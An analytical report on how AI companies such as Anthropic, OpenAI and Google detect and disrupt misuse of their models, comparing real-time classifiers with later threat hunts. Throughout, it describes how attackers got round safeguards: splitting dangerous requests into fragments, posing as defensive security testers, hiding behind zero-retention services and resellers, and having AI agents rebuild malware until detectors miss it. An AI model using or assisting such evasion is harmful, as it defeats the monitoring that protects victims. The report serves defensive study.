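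In the procurement case, GTG-27006, some requests did reveal the purpose. The user at the Moscow design bureau was trying to buy goods including German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrews. The enquiries to suppliers looked ordinary, but Anthropic found that the user also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

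A classifier trained on sanctions evasion might well have caught those briefings, but Anthropic mentions no such classifier, so the case is partly an example of misuse that nobody had written a rule for. An investigator who found a briefing would still need the ordinary requests to learn what goods the user wanted and who was supplying them.

GTG-30006 was an Iranian actor who used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those smaller requests.

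Experiments suggest that attackers can get many more correct answers by splitting up dangerous questions than by asking them directly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that attackers got correct answers to 1.3% of a set of dangerous multiple-choice biology questions by asking GPT-5 directly, and to 50.6% by splitting the questions up. Guessing accounts for some of the second figure.

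The refusals in the Iranian case may still have been useful. When someone makes openly malicious requests and then switches to harmless-looking ones, the refusals stay in the log, and an investigator can treat them as a lead and read what came afterwards.

### The five biology cases

Fragmented work at least looks harmful once someone puts the pieces together. Biological research can remain ambiguous even when the whole project is in view, as Anthropic found in five cases:

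| Subject | What the user wanted from Claude | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for research that could make the virus more dangerous | Blocked all of these requests |
| Avian influenza | Help with planning and analysing experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A grant application to study how the viruses evade the immune system | Let it through |
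| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to design new ones | Largely let it through |
| Toxins | Redesigned toxins, and progress reports for a national programme | Largely let it through |

Anthropic investigated the chikungunya requests, even though the classifier had already stopped them, because the applicants appeared to be civilians but intended to do the work at a military research institute. The investigation led to the platform, described earlier, that served dozens of life scientists.

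The platform used a zero data retention service to hide the content of its users' requests. But its developers had built it using other Claude accounts, and much of Anthropic's evidence seems to have come from those accounts. A search of stored conversations alone might never have led to the scientists, so the block was valuable mainly as a lead. It did not end the research, and Claude later gave editorial help with the project's written results.

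The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked this work on its stronger models, so all of it took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have lighter safeguards because they are less capable in biology. Anthropic estimates that Claude provided mostly clerical help. The classifiers therefore limited the harm, but an investigator who looked only at blocked requests on the newest models would have missed a research programme that probably had access to the virus.

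A reseller's customer had Opus 5 write the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. Other evidence came from the account, which logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

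The classifier let the venom and toxin work proceed by design. Anthropic's concerns came largely from the context. The venom project was part of a state-supported programme and involved relatives of export-controlled toxins. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

### Whether a classifier can judge intent

Anthropic's conclusion from these last two cases was that a classifier cannot judge intent in such technical work. Bayes' rule shows when this is true:

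odds of harmful intent after reading a request = odds before reading it × P(request | harmful user) / P(request | honest user).

If harmful and honest researchers are equally likely to send a request, the last fraction is 1, and the request gives no evidence of intent, so a better classifier would not help. Even a fairly suspicious request may not justify blocking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 researchers in a field has harmful aims, and that these researchers are ten times as likely as the others to send a certain request. A classifier that blocked the request would stop about a thousand honest researchers for each harmful one.

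The changes to Fable 5 fit this conclusion. Better rules let Anthropic remove most of the interruptions, but mainly for questions that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use work because it still had no good way to tell who was asking and why.

However, the conclusion applies only to classifiers that evaluate the content of a conversation. Anthropic now also considers account trust signals, such as a login route shared with a banned group of accounts. These signals can change the odds considerably, because few honest researchers share such a route.

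The investigators probably judged intent no better than the classifier did, even though they had far more context. Anthropic still does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin accounts for using Claude from regions where it doesn't offer Claude, so it never had to decide what the researchers intended.

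Anthropic has decided to restrict the most advanced biological capabilities to verified users. This means judging the person rather than the request, which should help honest specialists. It would help less with cases like these five. The avian influenza researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so credentials alone would not have been enough to judge the case. Verified users could also pass on requests from people nobody has checked, as resellers already do with ordinary accounts.

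### Detectors that remember earlier requests

Some researchers have tried to catch distributed misuse with automated detectors that compare each request with earlier ones. These detectors differ in whose requests they store.

The simplest tracks one user at a time. Brown and colleagues first tested how well a small open classifier classified prompts individually. They used the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.71 on ordinary attempts to trick a model into answering, but only 0.60 on pieces of split-up tasks. Training the classifier on similar pieces raised the second figure to 0.76.

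The team then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC for identifying harmful users from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model. The stored prompts evidently help much more when the model can reason well about them. The detector still raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history, and it depends on the provider being able to connect all of a person's requests.

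Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, extended the memory to all accounts. For each new request, their monitor follows these steps:

1. An ordinary classifier gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor turns the request and its context into an embedding and adds it to the cluster with the closest centre. If no centre is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
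3. Each cluster stores its most suspicious entries. If several of them have moderately high scores and the highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those entries together. It also does so when the new request is suspicious in itself.
4. The language model decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

Clio would be too slow for live traffic because it sorts a whole sample in each run. This monitor compares each new request only with the centres of existing clusters, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

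In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a classifier that checked one conversation at a time. It also caught ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because attackers reused similar prompts on different accounts. The main tests had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A large AI service probably has a much higher proportion of harmless traffic, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as that proportion grew.

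In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no reliable account data. They trained one model to produce similar embeddings for pieces of the same harmful task, even if the pieces are about different subjects. A second model, which they left unchanged, compares ordinary meaning, so that the detector does not treat people who share an interest as one attacker.

TwinGate had a recall above 76% on harmful tasks it had not seen, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. That is impressive for a detector that doesn't know who sent each request. But it could still mean nearly 2,000 false blocks per million honest requests, compared with 500 refusals of any kind by Anthropic's system. The test tasks also came from the same four public collections as the training tasks, so they were new examples of familiar kinds of harm.

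In a later study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors and found that none both stopped misuse split across accounts and kept false blocks low when the provider could not reliably tell which accounts belonged together. A live detector could use some of the evidence that investigators use to connect accounts, but it has to decide within moments, while an investigator can take days.

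### What these detectors still miss

Detectors with a memory let a provider anticipate more patterns, but someone still has to define the harm. The per-user detector was trained on questions that safety-trained models refuse, the monitor for distributed attacks applies a cybersecurity policy, and TwinGate was trained on about 8,700 known harmful aims. All three can recognise a familiar harm when it is split into pieces too small for an ordinary classifier to recognise.

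The monitor for distributed attacks would probably have missed the dating apps, because it examines a cluster only if some of its entries are at least slightly suspicious. Millions of affectionate messages would form large clusters, but if each message scored close to zero, even the highest scores in a cluster would add up to almost nothing. An investigator who noticed the same clusters could ask what kind of business was producing them and look up its advertising.

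A provider could instead ask the language model to report anything strange about a cluster, without giving it a list of harms. This would automate part of the search, but strangeness is a poor reason to refuse a request. If a live detector blocked the invented letters from grateful knee patients, and the letters turned out to be a language exercise, a whole class of students would lose access.

A detector that compares requests over time also needs a record of earlier requests. After the bans in May 2026, scientists on the chikungunya platform continued to access Claude through partners with zero data retention. A classifier can still screen each exchange under such an arrangement, but this kind of detector, like an investigator, would have few earlier requests to examine.

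Where logs do exist, these detectors could be most useful after a hunt. Investigators now know the pattern that the Bangladeshi operator repeated across 29 accounts, so if the operator returns, a detector that compares accounts would be much more likely to recognise that pattern than a per-account limit would.

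## How long detection takes: blocking at once and searching later

A live detector can recognise a returning operator within moments, but only after someone has found that operator once already. The first discovery can take months. The delay has four parts, each with its own causes:

1. First harmful use to first signal, such as a flag, a tip or an odd cluster of conversations.
2. First signal to recognition, when someone at the company understands what the user is doing.
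3. Recognition to ban.
4. Ban to a working detection rule.

Detection latency ends when the misuse is recognized, but the harm can continue until the user is banned, and other people can use the same method until a rule against it works.

How soon a rule first flags misuse depends on how good the rule is and how many harmful requests the operator sends. If a rule flags each harmful request with probability q, independently of the others, the first flag takes 1/q harmful requests on average. A rule that catches 90% of them needs about one. A rule that catches one in a thousand needs 1,000, which the espionage group GTG-1002 could have sent within minutes at its peak. If q is zero, the rule never flags the misuse. Blocking therefore detects misuse almost immediately when its designers anticipated it, but otherwise the delay has no upper limit.

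In the fastest case that Anthropic has published, it banned accounts before they were used to send a prompt. A North Korean group opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. The group sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests containing malware. Automated checks immediately banned two of the accounts, and the group abandoned the other two without using them. It had connected through IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. The group continued its campaign without Claude, and outside researchers say the campaign has compromised more than 140 victims.

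Investigators can take until long after the first signal to recognise misuse. The GTG-1002 attackers posed as employees of cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. According to Anthropic, this kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data in the case, which probably saved time. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they identified them, while still mapping the rest of the operation.

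### A worked example (invented numbers)

Suppose 100 harmful operations start in a year. Each does one unit of harm a day and ends after 200 days if nobody stops it. Seventy of them follow known patterns and 30 are new. A classifier immediately stops 80% of the known ones, or 56 operations, and none of the new ones. A hunt finds the other 44 after an average of 30 days.

| Defence | Calculation | Units of harm |
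|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 200 | 20,000 |
| Blocking alone | 44 × 200 | 8,800 |
| Hunting alone | 100 × 30 | 3,000 |
| Both | 44 × 30 | 1,320 |

Hunting alone does better than blocking alone here because the 44 operations that the classifier misses run for their full 200 days.

Let k be the share of operations that follow known patterns, p the share of those that the classifier stops, and T the average number of days a hunt takes to find the operations the classifier doesn't stop. With both defences, the harm is 100 × (1 − kp) × T. A perfect classifier (p = 1) would reduce it from 1,320 units to 900, while cutting T from 30 days to 20 would reduce it to 880. The faster hunt reduces harm slightly more because even a perfect classifier for known patterns would miss the 30 new operations.

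More generally, taking one day off T saves more harm than adding one percentage point to p when

T < 100 × (1 − kp) / k.

In this example the limit is about 63 days, so at 30 days the company should try to search faster. If only one operation in a hundred were new, the limit would be 21 days, and a better classifier would help more than faster searching.

The example overstates the benefit of hunting by assuming that the hunt eventually finds every operation. If it finds only half of the remaining operations and the others run for 200 days, the harm with both defences rises to 5,060 units. Cutting T to 20 days then reduces harm by only 220 units, while finding 60% of the remaining operations instead of 50% reduces it by 748. A company that judged its investigators by speed alone might push them towards the easy cases and end up with more harm.

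It is reasonable to assume that a campaign moving from victim to victim does the same amount of harm each day. The extortionist GTG-2002 may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, or about one every two days. Finding the operation a week earlier might have spared three or four of them.

The assumption is a poor fit for propaganda before an election. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to produce news articles, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so this ban came at least two months after the vote. A ban in November would also have come too late to help Moldovan voters.

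### The times that companies report

Threat reports rarely give enough dates to calculate how long detection took. The table shows what Anthropic has disclosed about nine cases. Where the September 2026 report gives no date for a ban, the table uses the period the whole report covers.

| Case | Start | Detection | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean fake-job campaign | 22 October 2024, when the group opened the accounts | Immediate | Immediate for two of four accounts |
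| GTG-2002, data extortion | Undisclosed | June 2025 | Undisclosed, but by August 2025 |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets | Undisclosed, but the campaign lasted nine months | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | Undisclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Over the following ten days |
| GTG-54002, fake news sites | Mid-2025, when the operator registered the domains | Signs of coordination on 11 September 2025 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
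| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| GTG-50014, data theft and extortion | Undisclosed, but attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks | Undisclosed | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Observed in spring 2026, with a month on stolen keys | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but by August 2026 |
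| GTG-27005, drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but by August 2026 |

The North Korean case, an automatic ban, is the only one with a date in every column. The best evidence on how long hunts take is the nine-month campaign described in Anthropic's August 2025 report. A Chinese actor used Claude to write scanning tools, crack passwords and plan movement through networks, and appears to have compromised major Vietnamese telecommunications providers and government databases. Anthropic says it found both this actor and GTG-2002 through "ad hoc threat hunting."

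The campaign lasted nine months, but investigators may have noticed the actor before it ended and watched for a while. The August report mentions additional monitoring and intelligence shared with authorities, but no ban.

In other cases the dates give only a minimum or maximum for how long detection took. The Russian freelancers worked on their drone swarm for at most three and a half months before Anthropic disrupted them. For the fake news sites, at least eleven weeks passed between the near-identical articles of 11 September 2025 and the ban. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on that date, but this may mean that the articles date from then and investigators noticed them later. The delay probably did little damage, because the sites had hardly any real readers.

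Security firms publish better figures for how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities. Some intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days.

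Compared with these figures, nine months seems long but not extraordinary. The figures measure something different, though, because Mandiant starts counting when a victim is broken into, while an AI company may see an attacker preparing before there is a victim. Both kinds of figure also leave out undiscovered operations, so the true delays are probably longer.

### Attacks that finish within hours

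Many attacks are over long before a hunt could find them. Anthropic found that GTG-50014, its label for suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, stole data in bulk from an enterprise software company within hours of first gaining access. In another break-in, the same attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

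The attackers often gave the AI a general goal, such as getting data out of a set of systems, and let it explore the systems, write and run scripts, and repeat until it had finished. This saves the time a person would need to learn an unfamiliar network.

If investigators run a query for this behaviour once a day, the chance that it runs during a given three-hour break-in is one in eight. Someone would still have to read the results, decide that the user was not a security tester, and ban the account before the break-in ended. Even an excellent hunt will therefore usually find such an attack only after it is over.

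The problem extends beyond AI-assisted attacks. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first compromised machine to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. A later CrowdStrike report (2026) describes a campaign that used hijacked access to AI models and made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which only an automatic limit could have interrupted.

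Malware can also quickly move out of an AI company's view. Clio led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware disguised as programs such as Zoom. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The submissions came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic says may mean the malware was already in use. Clio probably could not have found the developer in time to stop those first copies.

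A campaign can last weeks even when individual break-ins are fast. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from victims and used one for roughly three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity company and continue their attack on a non-profit organisation. A week-long hunt would have ended far too late to help whoever lost the key, but perhaps early enough to help the retailer.

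That margin can be small. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from one AI company and then tried similar attacks on about thirty others in roughly four days, so a search that took a week would have finished after the last attack.

### What a late discovery can still achieve

The most immediate benefit is often a warning to victims, many of whom may not know that anyone has broken in. Kutscher reports that organisations first detected malicious activity themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, so in almost half they first learned of it from an outside source.

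A warning is especially useful when the attacker has prepared to keep access to the victim's systems. The hacktivist GTG-50029 put malicious code into one victim's backups, so restoring the website from a backup would have infected it again. The hacktivist also installed a WordPress plugin that collected passwords and that administrators could not switch off from their dashboard. Anthropic learned these details from the investigation, and a victim could use them to remove the malicious code and the plugin properly. The company does not describe what it told this victim, but it reports contacting victims in the GTG-50014 case.

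Banning an attacker from Claude does not remove the attacker from a victim's network. GTG-1002 apparently handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and in at least one break-in Claude created a hidden user account through which the attackers could return. The ShinyHunters affiliates also created new credentials in victims' systems, which would still work after a password change. Banned attackers could use these accounts and credentials to get back in unless someone finds and removes them.

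A later search can still spare future victims. GTG-50029 broke into at least 14 organisations. If all those break-ins were spread evenly over the month when it used stolen keys, ending the campaign a week early would have spared about three of them. The owner of a stolen key can also revoke it, which locks the attacker out even if nobody knows who they are.

Nothing can recover data that an attacker has already copied. The affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. Banks can replace the cards, but the data also included hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, which are much harder to replace. The hacktivist GTG-50029 took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions, and made people searchable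 by name on the dark web. A ban after that point could not make those opinions private again.

### From a finding to a working rule

How fast a finding becomes a rule depends mostly on the kind of rule. A company can add a known domain or IP address to a list almost at once, and the North Korean case shows that such a list can work before a user sends the first prompt. A rule based on a prompt template takes a little more care because honest users may have copied the template. A classifier for a new kind of behaviour takes longest because somebody has to define the behaviour, produce training examples and check how many honest users the classifier would block.

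Companies seldom say when they added new rules, but Anthropic's reports give a rough timeline of its work on detecting AI-run cyberattacks. The company says it discovered GTG-2002 in June 2025. In August it said it had begun developing a classifier for that kind of activity. It detected GTG-1002 in mid-September, and by November it had improved its cyber classifiers but was still prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues still described detection signals for multistep autonomous attacks as under development.

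A year after the first case, at least part of the general solution was unfinished, though some useful rules were surely working long before then and the attacks kept changing. A list of known addresses would have been ready much sooner but would have done little to stop a different group with the same idea.

Attackers also shorten the useful life of a rule. The Russian espionage actor GTG-20006, which Anthropic associates, in line with public reporting, with the group known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Its AI agents rebuilt detected malware in a loop:

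1. Check whether any security product detects the actor's malware.
2. If one does, find the part that gave the malware away, change it and rebuild the program.
3. Repeat until no product detects it.
4. Put the new version on a disposable server, ready for the next attack.

The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Some of the malware also froze security updates on victims' computers, so a new signature might never have reached them. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around traditional detections faster than defenders develop them.

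This loop depends on quick feedback about what defenders can detect. Real-time blocking gives an attacker that feedback, because a refused request shows that something in it was recognisable. One of the companies Anthropic accuses of copying Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

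A hunt through stored conversations gives an attacker no feedback until the ban, so the attacker can't easily test against it. Repeated rebuilding of malware may even be easier to find in a usage log than on a victim's computer. The malware changes each time, but the requests to identify what a security product flagged and rebuild the program are likely to stay similar.

Other actors adapt quickly too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that when a new Claude model came out, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its copying traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. That is early compared with other cases in these reports, although MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude over the campaign.

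### When banned actors return

Many banned actors return. OpenAI's June 2025 report calls an influence operation named STORM-2035 "recidivist". The Kenyan case at Anthropic began with repeat offenders at OpenAI, so an actor may also reappear at a different company. The platform that served virologists was back within days of its ban.

Bans achieve more when the company quickly finds the actor's new accounts. If an actor needs r days to return after each ban, and the company needs T days to find and ban the new accounts, the actor is active for T/(T + r) of the time. With invented values of 5 for r and 30 for T, the actor is active for 30/35, or 86%, of the time, and the bans achieve little. If a rule built from the first investigation reduces T to one day, the share falls to 1/6, or 17%.

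Making it harder for the actor to return also helps. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. If such checks increased r from 5 days to 20 but investigators still needed 30 days to find the new accounts, the actor would be active for 60% of the time. In this example, a rule that recognises the old behaviour helps far more than a slower sign-up, provided the actor keeps behaving the same way.

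## How much published threat reports can prove

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, six weapons cases and five biology cases, as well as break-ins, surveillance systems, scams and model copying. For these cases to show that hunting works, the company must have described them correctly, hunts must have found them, and they must make up a large share of all misuse.

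Outsiders can check some of the facts in these reports. Some of the cases clearly came from hunts, although others began with a tip or an automatic flag. Even a long list of cases can't show what share of the misuse it covers.

### Which cases get published

Suppose that M harmful operations take place, a company finds a share r of them, and it publishes a share s of what it finds. Readers then see M × r × s cases. If they see 20 cases, there could have been 25 operations, with the company finding all of them and publishing 80%, or 2,000 operations, with the company finding 5% and publishing 20% of those it found.

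Published cases are also selected rather than random. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. Guru and colleagues studied a broader group of 832 banned accounts, but they still picked accounts with enough detail to match to MITRE's catalogue. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code. A coding agent probably leaves more technical detail than a chat does, so the share among all accounts banned for cyber misuse could be lower.

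Careless operators are also easier to catch. The Iranian propagandists hid their location but then named their institutions to Claude, which made attribution much easier. If the reports mostly cover careless operators, that could partly explain why the influence operations in them so rarely reach a real audience. Anthropic says it stopped several before they could build an audience, which may well be true. But the operators it caught may also have been less capable, and many influence operations might fail even without interference.

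A company's own interests can affect what it publishes. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices in the US. OpenAI also links a second Chinese campaign to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had been compromised. OpenAI needs data centres and has an interest in associating their critics with Beijing. Still, it accepts in the report that the debate about energy prices is legitimate and says that most of the posts drew little or no engagement. A company trying to exaggerate the threat would probably have written a more alarming report.

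### How many innocent people a search catches

Published cases have passed an investigator's review, so readers don't see the innocent accounts that the search also found. A great many accounts can fall into this group when misuse is rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 20 million accounts and 400 of them belong to misusers. A search flags 99% of the misusers and clears 99% of everyone else. It finds 396 misusers, but it also flags 1% of the other 19,999,600 accounts, or about 200,000 innocent people.

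If staff read conversations from every flagged account, they would read those of about 505 innocent people for each misuser. At five minutes per account, reviewing all the flagged accounts would take one person about eight years of full-time work. For even half of the flagged accounts to belong to misusers, the search would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 50,000 innocent accounts.

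A second stage of review makes the task manageable. Suppose that a model reads summaries of each flagged account's activity and passes on 95% of the remaining misusers but only 1% of the innocent accounts:

| Stage | Misusers remaining | Innocent accounts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 400 | 19,999,600 |
| After the search | 396 | About 200,000 |
| After the second stage | 376 | About 2,000 |

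For each misuser whose conversations staff read, they now also read those of about five innocent people. But recall falls from 99% to 94% because the second stage discards 20 misusers. It also can't recover the four that the search missed.

The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security testers whose work looks like an attack in both the search and the summaries. If the second stage flags all of them, staff will have to read about 11,900 innocent accounts instead of 2,000.

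A good lead can help as much as a second stage. If a tip narrows the search to 20,000 accounts that include 40 misusers, the same 99% search flags about 40 misusers and 200 innocent people. That is again about five innocent people for each misuser, without a better search. This is a strong reason to start from specific leads, although the narrowed search will miss any misusers outside the 20,000 accounts.

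All of this assumes that someone can eventually tell who is innocent, but an investigator who reads everything may still be unable to say whether a case like the chikungunya one was a false alarm. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein of Anthropic told *The New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone in that case meant to turn the research into a weapon.

Threat reports rarely give the numbers needed to calculate the share of false alarms. Anthropic came closest with its 30-day sweep, but it did not say how many people's conversations its staff read.

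### Estimating what a search misses

Recall is harder to measure than false alarms, because nobody reviews the accounts that a search leaves out. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much. With 400 misusers among 20 million accounts, a sample of 50,000 would contain one misuser on average.

A company could instead plant test accounts. Colleagues would open, say, 50 accounts that imitate misuse, without telling the investigators which ones they were. If the investigators found 35, the estimated recall would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. But the accounts would contain only the kinds of misuse that those colleagues thought of, so the estimate would probably be too high for new tactics, which hunts are supposed to find.

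*Capture–recapture* avoids this problem by using real misuse. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company could run two independent hunts, one based on prompt templates, for example, and the other on payment data. If the hunts find n₁ and n₂ operations, and m operations appear in both results, the estimated total is

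N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the template hunt finds 60 operations, the payment hunt finds 50, and 20 appear in both. The template hunt found 20 of the payment hunt's 50, so its recall is probably about 40%. If its 60 operations are 40% of the total, the total is 150. The two hunts together found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 operations, for a combined recall of 60%.

The formula assumes that an operation found in one hunt is no more or less likely to turn up in the other. This is often false, because a careless operator is easy to find in several ways. Suppose there are 300 operations, 50 careless and 250 careful, and each hunt finds 80% of the careless ones and 8% of the careful ones. Each hunt finds 60 operations, and about 34 appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 107, so the company would think it had found about 80% of all operations when it had found 29%.

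The formula also leaves out operations that neither hunt could have found, such as those run entirely under zero data retention. For both reasons, a company should usually treat the estimated number of operations as a minimum and the estimated recall as a maximum.

Cases that outsiders expose can serve as one of the two searches. Suppose journalists and security firms expose 12 operations that used a company's model, and the company had already found nine of them. Its estimated recall would be 75%, although outsiders also tend to find the more conspicuous operations. GTG-04001, the operation around a Central African radio station, would count as a miss because Anthropic first learned of it from All Eyes on Wagner.

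Readers can't calculate recall from the origins of published cases, because those cases exclude any operation that everyone missed. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases came from outside tips, but the other seven don't show that Anthropic finds seven in nine operations without help.

Other AI companies could use Google's zero-day case for such a test. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model helped a criminal find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Other providers could search their logs for the exploit. If one found it in an account that it had not already identified, it would have discovered misuse that it had missed.

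None of the four companies whose reports are compared below appears to have published an estimate of recall for its hunts on real traffic. The closest published figures come from tests with artificial conversations, such as those for Clio, and measure how well a tool handles misuse planted in them.

### How four companies report their cases

The four companies see different parts of an operation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports start mostly from what users asked a model to do. Google combines its Gemini records with investigations of break-ins. Microsoft (2026) studied a Russian campaign from the victims' side, mainly through malware and network traffic.

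| Report | Indicators | Measure of impact | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | None made public | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins | Little that the public can check |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Domains, IP addresses and fake accounts in many cases | Victims or stolen records for break-ins, and a rating for influence operations | Other companies and investigators, in some cases |
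| OpenAI, February 2026 | Names of fake firms and services, with screenshots | Views of posts, and scammers' own claims | An FBI warning about one scam |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Names of malware, with excerpts from code and prompts | Mainly whether attackers had put a tool to use | The security firm ESET found one of the malware programs first |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 12 domains, addresses and file hashes, most with search queries | "Widespread" compromise, without a count of victims | An earlier report by the security firm ReliaQuest |

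A usage log is the best evidence that someone used AI. Google and Microsoft sometimes have to infer AI use from the style of the code instead. Google's evidence in the zero-day case included an invented severity score and explanatory notes that read like a textbook. These are reasonable clues, but a person could have written such notes, and a careful attacker could delete them.

A usage log is poor evidence of impact. In an operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", scammers in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI first says they were likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. In its section on impact, it says the main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it can't verify their claims. Readers who see only the first statement will be too confident in the number of victims.

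In the Malaysian election case, Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, so even accurate view counts would have included views the operators had faked.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which mainly measures how far content spreads between platforms and communities. It runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The Bangladeshi fake news operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The fake news sites in GTG-54002 published thousands of articles but are in Category Two. The ratings are useful for comparing operations, but they don't measure whether the content changed anyone's mind.

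View counts can't show this either, and they may reveal little about AI's contribution. OpenAI found that some posts from the Rybar network received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the AI-generated text.

Publishing indicators and queries lets people outside a company test its work and find mistakes. One of Microsoft's queries looks for victims by listing programs and archives that appeared on a computer within two minutes of a connection check. But its list of connection-check addresses includes a Google address that many ordinary web pages also use, so the query will probably return many innocent downloads. Microsoft warns that not every result will be malicious. Another query compares a domain name with a part of a web address that comes after the domain, so as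 printed it could never find a match.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the Chinese group that used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign, drew immediate criticism. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers and AI practitioners called it "made up" or accused the company of overstating the incident. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that the report gave defenders no indicators.

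CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gives the most detailed account of the argument. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's results were.

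Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont, since some defenders could act on the findings, but it doesn't answer Tentler, because the public still can't check the findings.

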